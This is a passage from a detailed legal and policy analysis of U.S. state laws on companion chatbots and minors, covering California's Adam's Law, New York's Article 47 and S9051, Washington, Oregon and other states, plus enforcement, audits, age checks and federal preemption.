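- give the child a direct way to reach 988, the national crisis line, or an equivalent service.

An operator can comply by connecting the child to a crisis line instead of telling a parent, even if a parent's account is linked, although some news reports say that operators must always tell parents. An alternative to parental notice makes sense because many children will have no linked parent and some parents are themselves the danger, but the law lets operators choose the crisis line over parental notice in every case. OpenAI says ChatGPT advised Adam Raine to seek help. A direct connection to a crisis line goes further than that advice, but it would not have alerted his parents.

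Section 21812.5 separately requires an operator to notify a parent as soon as practicable, if it has not already done so, when it knows that a child user has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations with the companion chatbot". The operator must also preserve for at least three years any conversations that show self-harm or a risk of it, and may not delete the account during that time. The quoted phrase may cover cases in which the operator learns of the harm from the conversations, or only those in which it knows that the conversations led to the harm, which operators will rarely concede.

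The duty to preserve conversations also applies once an operator has warned a parent of an imminent threat, but apparently not if it has only connected the child to a crisis line. This gives an operator worried about lawsuits a reason to choose the crisis line, since a family could later use the preserved records against it.

### Audits and reports

A child safety audit is an independent check of whether an operator has the controls the law requires. The first is due by January 1, 2029, or before the operator first makes a companion chatbot public, whichever is later. After that, operators need an audit every two years, and another before any substantial modification that they assess as riskier for children. Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt until 2032. This exemption probably covers most companies that sell only companion apps, whose products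 are the most intimate.

Adam's Law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a bill to regulate AI auditors. The first version applies only if AB 1405 fails to take effect by January 1, 2027. It has its own rules on auditors' independence and competence, and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on September 9, so the second version should apply. The second version omits those rules because AB 1405 has similar ones, which require auditors to register with the state and avoid conflicts of interest.

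The first audits are due by January 1, 2029. That is also the state's deadline for setting up the register of auditors and the day the ban on unregistered auditors begins. An auditor who finishes in 2028 may therefore work under neither set of detailed rules, although Adam's Law still requires the auditor to be an independent third party.

Operators must send the attorney general a summary of each audit within 30 business days of receiving it and post a shorter summary online within 90 days. The attorney general can obtain the full report "for cause" but must keep it confidential.

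### How the bill changed after June

The Assembly privacy committee considered the version of June 25. Legislators weakened its enforcement before the final vote but tightened several rules on what chatbots may do:

| Subject | June 25 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Every year, once the attorney general had issued regulations | Every two years, with the first due by 2029 and smaller operators exempt until 2032 |
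| Outside scrutiny | Researchers could study anonymized audit data, and the attorney general reported yearly | Neither |
| Parental notice | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of covered harm, if accounts were linked | One of two permitted responses to an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm |
| Punitive damages | Available to prosecutors and families | Removed |
| Simulated romance | No explicit ban | Banned |
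| Flattery | No "excessively sycophantic" replies, defined by their effect on engagement and autonomy | No praise or flattery disproportionate to the context |
| Push notifications | Off during specified hours | Off at all times |

The ban on romance may have been a response to requests from the Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute for elements of a New York bill. The committee's staff suggested that the California bill's author consider aligning the two bills.

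### What happens to SB 243

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three duties toward users known to be minors, which cover AI disclosure, break reminders and sexual content. The deletion has no separate start date, so it takes effect with the rest of the act on January 1, 2027. The replacement duties do not begin until July 1, 2027.

For six months, California will require operators to do less for children than it did in 2026. SB 243's crisis protocol will still apply to users of every age, as will its general rule against misleading people into thinking a chatbot is human. But no state chatbot rule will require break reminders or limit sexual content for minors. TechNet had asked legislators to remove the overlap between the two laws, which may explain why they deleted these requirements from SB 243 but not the timing. The duty to determine users' ages also has no delayed start date, so operators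 will have to find out which users are children six months before they owe those children any special protection.

The change also affects what families can recover. SB 243's minimum of $1,000 per violation still applies to the duties that remain, including the crisis protocol, but no longer to the three deleted duties. Under Adam's Law, a child must show actual harm and can recover only actual damages and attorney's fees. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. Families can sue under Adam's Law over the crisis protocol, defaults, notices, safeguards and prohibited behavior, including advertising during a chat that violates the law's advertising rules. They cannot sue under it over age checks, risk assessments, the sale of a child's personal information or a failure to notify them under section 21812.5. The law leaves other legal claims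 intact, so a suit like the Raines' could still go ahead.

Public prosecutors can enforce all of Adam's Law, whereas SB 243 gave them no role. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. If one violation affects 1,000 children, the maximum is $5 million if it was negligent and $15 million if it was intentional.

Those totals depend on how a court counts violations, which the final law does not settle. An industry coalition led by CalChamber warned in its comments on the June version that each missed notice could count separately. If an operator negligently failed to send ten notices to each of 1,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million on that reading, or $5 million if the court treated the whole failure as one violation.

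### Objections and replies

The free-speech objection first raises the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech. The Assembly committee's staff argued that the First Amendment protects people and the messages they choose to send, whereas a language model composes text that nobody at the company has chosen. They cited the law professor Cass Sunstein, who writes that AI, like a toaster, has no rights of its own. They also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested in a 2024 social media case that protection may weaken as software makes more of the choices. The staff concluded that, until a court rules otherwise, the state can restrict AI that operates on its own.

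That conclusion is too confident. Sunstein also warns that limits on AI's output may violate people's rights, presumably including those of users who want to read it. The law professor Eugene Volokh and his co-authors, whom the staff also cited, think that AI output may count as people's speech when those people have carefully shaped it to express their own views. OpenAI publishes rules on how its models should talk to teenagers, which makes it harder to claim that nobody chose what ChatGPT tells them. The ruling in Garcia was also provisional.

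The time limits and the ban on push notifications are safer from legal challenge than the ban on excessive flattery. They govern how a product works, so a court could uphold them without deciding whether a chatbot's output is speech. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* notes that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, found that a trade group had failed to show that algorithmic feeds were expressive speech. The flattery ban regulates the words themselves, and its standard is vague. The American Innovators Network made this complaint about the June version, and the new wording is simpler but hardly more precise. If a court strikes down one provision, the others can remain in force.

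Age checks raise a different concern because adults must go through them too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation believes that AB 1043 is unconstitutional and threatens privacy. In its letter on AB 1856, it thanked legislators for removing language that would have extended the age signal to browsers and websites (EFF, 2026). The removal may have left people who use chatbots on the web with less privacy, since the signal reveals only an age bracket and, without it, an operator may ask for a face scan or an identity document. EFF may still be right about the web as a whole, because the signal would have reached far more sites than those with chatbots.

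The American Innovators Network also argued that yearly assessments and audits would burden startups disproportionately. Legislators largely addressed this by tying assessments to releases and exempting smaller companies from audits until 2032. Startups must still meet the other duties, and age checks may be expensive for them. TechNet objected that the time limits were unsuitable for a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. A parent can lift the limits, but a student whose parents never link an account cannot.

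TechNet also thought it was too early to legislate again, since nobody yet knew whether SB 243 was working. But SB 243's reports will contain little more than counts of crisis referrals and descriptions of protocols, so legislators who waited for them would have learned little about whether children were safer.

Some advocates wanted a stronger bill. CFT, a teachers' union, asked for a ban on chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy, affection or friendship with children, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted to stop companies from training AI on children's conversations. The final law bans romance and the encouragement of emotional reliance, but a chatbot can still present itself as a 12-year-old's friend. CFT's objection is fair if the relationship itself endangers children. But a ban on simulated friendship would come close to the ban on companion chatbots for minors that Newsom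 had refused to sign.

No company appears to have challenged Adam's Law in court by early December 2026. The suits that Meta, Google and TikTok filed in November concern AB 1709, a law from the same package that bars social media companies from offering "addictive" features to children under 16 (Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*). OpenAI supports Adam's Law and is unlikely to challenge it, but trade groups still could. Litigation over SB 976 could also affect Adam's Law, which uses SB 976's age standard for users without an age signal. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to block SB 976's age checks for now, according to the Daily Journal. If a court later strikes them down, operators will have no clear standard for checking the ages of people who use chatbots on the web.

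## Finding which rules apply in New York and other states

California's laws protect only users in California. An operator with users across the country must also follow the rules of each other state where it has users. New York's rules took effect first.

### New York's Article 47

New York legislators passed Article 47 of the General Business Law in May 2025 as part of the state budget. It took effect on November 5, 2025, eight weeks before SB 243 did.

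The law covers any "AI companion". Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines this as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship through all three features in the final AB 1064: memory of earlier sessions, unprompted questions about emotions, and dialogue on personal matters. The definition excludes customer service bots, internal business tools, and systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Character.AI is almost certainly covered. ChatGPT is a harder case because OpenAI could argue that it markets ChatGPT mainly as a tool for getting things done.

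In New York, an operator has two duties that protect adults as well as children. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires a crisis protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect and address talk of suicide or self-harm, and that refers the user to 988 or another crisis service. The operator must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Under the Senate's *Notifications* (2025), this notice is due at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025), Assemblymember Alex Bores defended the repeated notices, saying that people start to treat AI as human even when they know they are talking to AI, and that a reminder interrupts this.

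Individuals cannot sue under Article 47, although some websites report that they can. The New York State Senate's *Enforcement* (2025) gives the right to sue only to the attorney general, who can seek an injunction and penalties of up to $15,000 per day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, a guide by the law firm Manatt, confirms that there is no private cause of action.

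The mistake probably comes from an earlier bill with the same article number, the New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025). It would have let people sue if a violation led to physical injury through self-harm, or to physical or financial harm by someone else. It would also have required a notice that the companion was "unable to feel human emotion". *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, mistakenly describes that wording as current law.

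### New York's ban on unsafe features for minors

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced S9051 in January 2026. According to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, she and Bores developed it with Attorney General Letitia James, who would enforce it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reported that the Senate passed the bill in the first week of June and the Assembly then passed it unanimously on June 5.

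*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on October 28, but *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'* (Gioino, 2026) gives the date as October 27. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. At the signing ceremony, Hochul read a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

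The final text, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features. With a minor, a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions, or deceive minors about being a machine
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
- offer personal opinions, make emotional appeals, flatter the user, or raise the user's emotions unprompted
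- use personal or health information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and suitable adults
- put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails, or produce sexually explicit content.

The twelfth item lets the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

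S9051 resembles AB 1064, but it bans the features and lets children use a chatbot without them. AB 1064 covered only chatbots with three companion traits, whereas S9051 covers any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which describes almost every chatbot. It exempts customer service, research and productivity tools, but only if they cannot respond on other topics, so a general-purpose assistant doesn't qualify.

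The list is so broad that it will cause problems. A chatbot that calls itself a student's tutor arguably implies a professional relationship, and one that tells a student which of two essays is better may be giving a personal opinion. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures against most such behavior. S9051 has no such wording, so an operator's best defense for an unintended reply may be that the reply was not a "design feature".

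The rule on memory could also make children less safe. If a 15-year-old mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, the chatbot is not allowed to use that information on Tuesday, even to respond more carefully. Adam's Law avoids this by letting operators retain what they need to keep a child safe. The attorney general can issue regulations under S9051 and would do well to address this.

An operator must treat a user as a minor, and withhold the banned features, until it determines that the user is an adult. If no state regulations on age assurance are in force, the operator must use a reasonable method that guards against circumvention. It cannot accept a user's own claim to be an adult. It must offer a choice of methods, at least one of which either does not rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the data afterward.

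Only the attorney general can sue, and she can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The January version, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), would have let injured people sue too. If a chatbot encouraged a user to do something self-destructive and the user did it, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the injury unless the defendant showed otherwise. Legislators dropped this clause, which was the bill's greatest benefit to families because they must otherwise prove causation themselves. But they tightened the flattery rule, which in the January version banned only flattery that took priority over the user's safety.

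### Washington and Oregon

Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 became law in March 2026, and both take effect on January 1, 2027. Gluck, in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, sets out their provisions:

| | Washington HB 2225 | Oregon SB 1546 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any chatbot that gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions | Only systems designed to simulate a relationship through memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue |
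| Test for a minor | The operator knows the user is a minor, or the chatbot is "directed to minors" | The operator knows or "has reason to believe" the user is a minor |
| Manipulative techniques with minors | Eight, including excessive praise, romantic bonds, discouraging breaks, isolating the child, and asking for gifts or purchases to maintain the relationship | Variable rewards, guilt or loneliness when the user tries to leave, and false claims about what the chatbot is |
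| Private remedy | A suit under the state's Consumer Protection Act, with no fixed minimum | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

Washington's definition of a companion chatbot is close to SB 243's and may cover tutoring tools and general assistants. Oregon's follows New York's Article 47 and exempts software that operates solely for education, productivity or patient care.

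Oregon's test for whether a user is a minor is harder to avoid than SB 243's, since an operator that sees a user discussing tenth-grade homework probably has reason to believe the user is a child. Washington's phrase "directed to minors" could cover an app with cartoon characters even if the operator doesn't know any user's age, but the law does not define the phrase or authorize an agency to define it.

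Oregon's and Washington's laws differ less than Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* suggests. It calls Oregon the only one of the three West Coast states with broader limits on behavior, such as a ban on simulated emotional dependence. Washington also bans simulated romance and encouraging inappropriate emotional dependence, although it classes them as manipulative techniques. Oregon's law also includes an idea about rewards that California dropped from SB 243 under pressure.

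Some of the wording is hard to apply. Washington forbids chatbots to encourage minors to withhold information from parents or "other trusted adults", a rule that could be dangerous to enforce if a parent is abusing the child. Oregon's law goes further than SB 243 by requiring the crisis protocol to provide "additional intervention" when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, but it does not specify what the operator should do.

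### The other states

Eight more states have enacted companion chatbot laws. The table takes its effective dates from *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) and *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (Orrick, 2026), and its reminder intervals from *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (MultiState, 2026) and *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc).

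| State | Law | Takes effect | Reminders that the user is talking to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | HB 1263 | 2027 | Every three hours |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | October 1, 2026, or 2027 | Every three hours; hourly for minors |
| Georgia | SB 540 | 2027 | Every three hours; sources differ on whether minors need them hourly |
| Hawaii | SB 3001 | In effect by September 1, 2026 | Hourly for minors |
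| Idaho | SB 1297 | July 1, 2027 | Every three hours for minors |
| Iowa | SF 2417 | 2027 | Every three hours |
| Nebraska | LB 525 | July 1, 2027 | Every three hours for minors |
| Rhode Island | S 2195 | 2027 | Every three hours |

Sources disagree on when Connecticut's law takes effect. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* gives October 1, 2026, but Tobey and colleagues list it among the laws starting in 2027. An operator with users in Connecticut is safer assuming the earlier date until it has checked the act.

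Arizona's legislature also passed a bill, HB 2311, but Governor Katie Hobbs had vetoed it by June 2026.

That month, MultiState counted twelve states but named only eleven, while Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, counted eleven and noted that Hawaii's bill awaited the governor's signature. Hawaii then became the twelfth. The total was still twelve on September 1: the eight states in the table plus California, New York, Oregon and Washington. Adam's Law and S9051 came later but did not add a state. Bills in Michigan and Pennsylvania had each passed one chamber by late August, so the December total is at least twelve.

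Gluck and Fryc listed a higher number in late August, 16 enacted laws in 15 states, because they used a wider definition that included Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, whose laws are about chatbots but not specifically companion chatbots. New Hampshire, for example, made it child endangerment for a chatbot to encourage a child toward self-harm, violence, drug use or sexually explicit conduct, according to ABA Journal's *State Regulation*.

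### How an operator can work out its duties

Suppose an operator offers a general-purpose assistant that remembers users and sometimes asks how they are feeling. In January 2027, a 15-year-old starts using it for homework and then for personal conversations. The operator first needs to know where she is, because S9051 protects users who are physically in New York, wherever the company is based. The operator can then work through four questions.

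1. **Is the product covered?** In Washington it probably is, because it can sustain a relationship. In Oregon and under New York's Article 47, the answer depends on whether the operator designed it to simulate one. S9051 covers it in any case. So may the laws of Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska once they take effect, since Eichen and Leong find that those states regulate publicly available services that mainly simulate human conversation, whether or not they are built for companionship.
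2. **Is the user a minor?** In New York the operator must treat her as one unless it has properly determined that she is an adult. In Oregon her homework is probably enough of a clue. In Washington the extra duties apply if the operator actually knows her age or has aimed the product at minors.
3. **What must it show, and when?** Washington requires a notice at the start and every hour for a known minor, or every three hours for an adult. Oregon requires the operator to tell a minor that she is talking to AI, and to repeat this every three hours with a suggestion to take a break. Article 47 requires a notice at the start and every three hours. One hourly message that includes the break suggestion would satisfy the timing rules in all three states, although adults would see it more often than any of these laws requires.
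4. **Who can sue?** In New York only the attorney general can sue under these laws. In Oregon an injured user can. In Washington both the attorney general and injured users can, under the Consumer Protection Act.

The answer to the last question greatly affects the cost of a breach. Suppose a companion app covered in all three states shows no reminders for 30 days, and the operator knows the affected users are teenagers. Under Article 47, the maximum is 30 times $15,000, or $450,000, regardless of how many users the app has in New York.

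Oregon has no such ceiling. Like SB 243, its law does not settle how to count violations, so a teenager who missed one reminder a day could recover $30,000 or only $1,000. Once users together had proved more than 450 violations, the total owed would exceed New York's maximum. But, as in California, each user must first show that a violation injured them.

Washington offers users less. HB 2225 has no statutory damages, although a Future of Privacy Forum article says in one summary that the state has them, before correctly explaining that it doesn't. The Consumer Protection Act compensates people for injury to their business or property. A judge can triple the damages, but the increased award may not exceed $25,000. A teenager who had paid $60 for the app might recover $180, plus attorney's fees. The act does not compensate for emotional distress or a death, so a bereaved family would have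 to rely on other claims, such as product liability.

S9051 could cost operators the most. If a court counted each reply as a violation, an operator whose chatbot sent one prohibited reply to each of 100 children could owe $2.5 million.

### Google's part in drafting state bills

Many of these laws look alike, and Google may be one reason. NPR investigated the company's role in September 2026 in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*. Six months earlier, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* had compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six had a similar structure to Oregon's law but were more favorable to companies in three ways:

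- All except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service. Critics said this could exempt popular chatbots from companies such as Google and Meta.
- They limited who could take an operator to court, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the attorney general.
- They narrowed the test for a minor. Arizona's bill, for instance, protected only "an account holder who is a minor", which would leave out a child who used a free chatbot without an account.

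Google had publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing on March 18. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its role, and neither did the bills' sponsors. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google, said he had not seen a model bill. He said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers on individual provisions.

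This is good evidence that Google influenced the bills, but similar wording does not prove that Google wrote all six. Legislators copy from other states, and advocacy groups also offer them drafts, such as the *People-First Chatbot Bill* from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. The content of the exemptions matters more than who wrote them, because a child can become as attached to a chatbot inside a social media app as to one in its own app.

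Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho enacted their bills. Nebraska's LB 1185 stalled, but legislators passed a conversational AI safety act through another bill, LB 525. Any of the final laws may differ from the March wording, because legislators could still amend it. One of Transformer's anonymous sources said Colorado legislators were already discussing whether to remove the exemptions.

### Federal preemption

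Congress could preempt much of this state law, meaning override it with federal law on the same matter. It does not appear to have done so by early December 2026, so operators must still comply with the state laws.

President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. His executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft federal legislation that would preempt them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The order also says the draft legislation should not preempt state child-safety protections, which presumably include most of the rules on minors described here. But that exemption applies only to the draft legislation, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law.

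It also does not bind Congress, where the bills closest to these state laws are about child safety. The KIDS Act, which had passed the House by late August according to Gluck and Fryc, includes the Safeguarding Adolescents from Exploitative Bots Act. That part would create a federal standard for AI disclosure, breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use, and mental health safeguards, according to IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*. Two Senate bills on chatbots, the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act, had passed committee.

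A general exemption for child safety would do little to preserve state laws under a bill like the KIDS Act, because the federal rules would also be about protecting children. The outcome depends on whether Congress sets a minimum that states may exceed or a single national rule. New York could keep its twelve prohibitions under a minimum. A single rule modeled on the common state provisions could override them, along with the audits in Adam's Law, and leave children in both states with protections closer to those of 2025.
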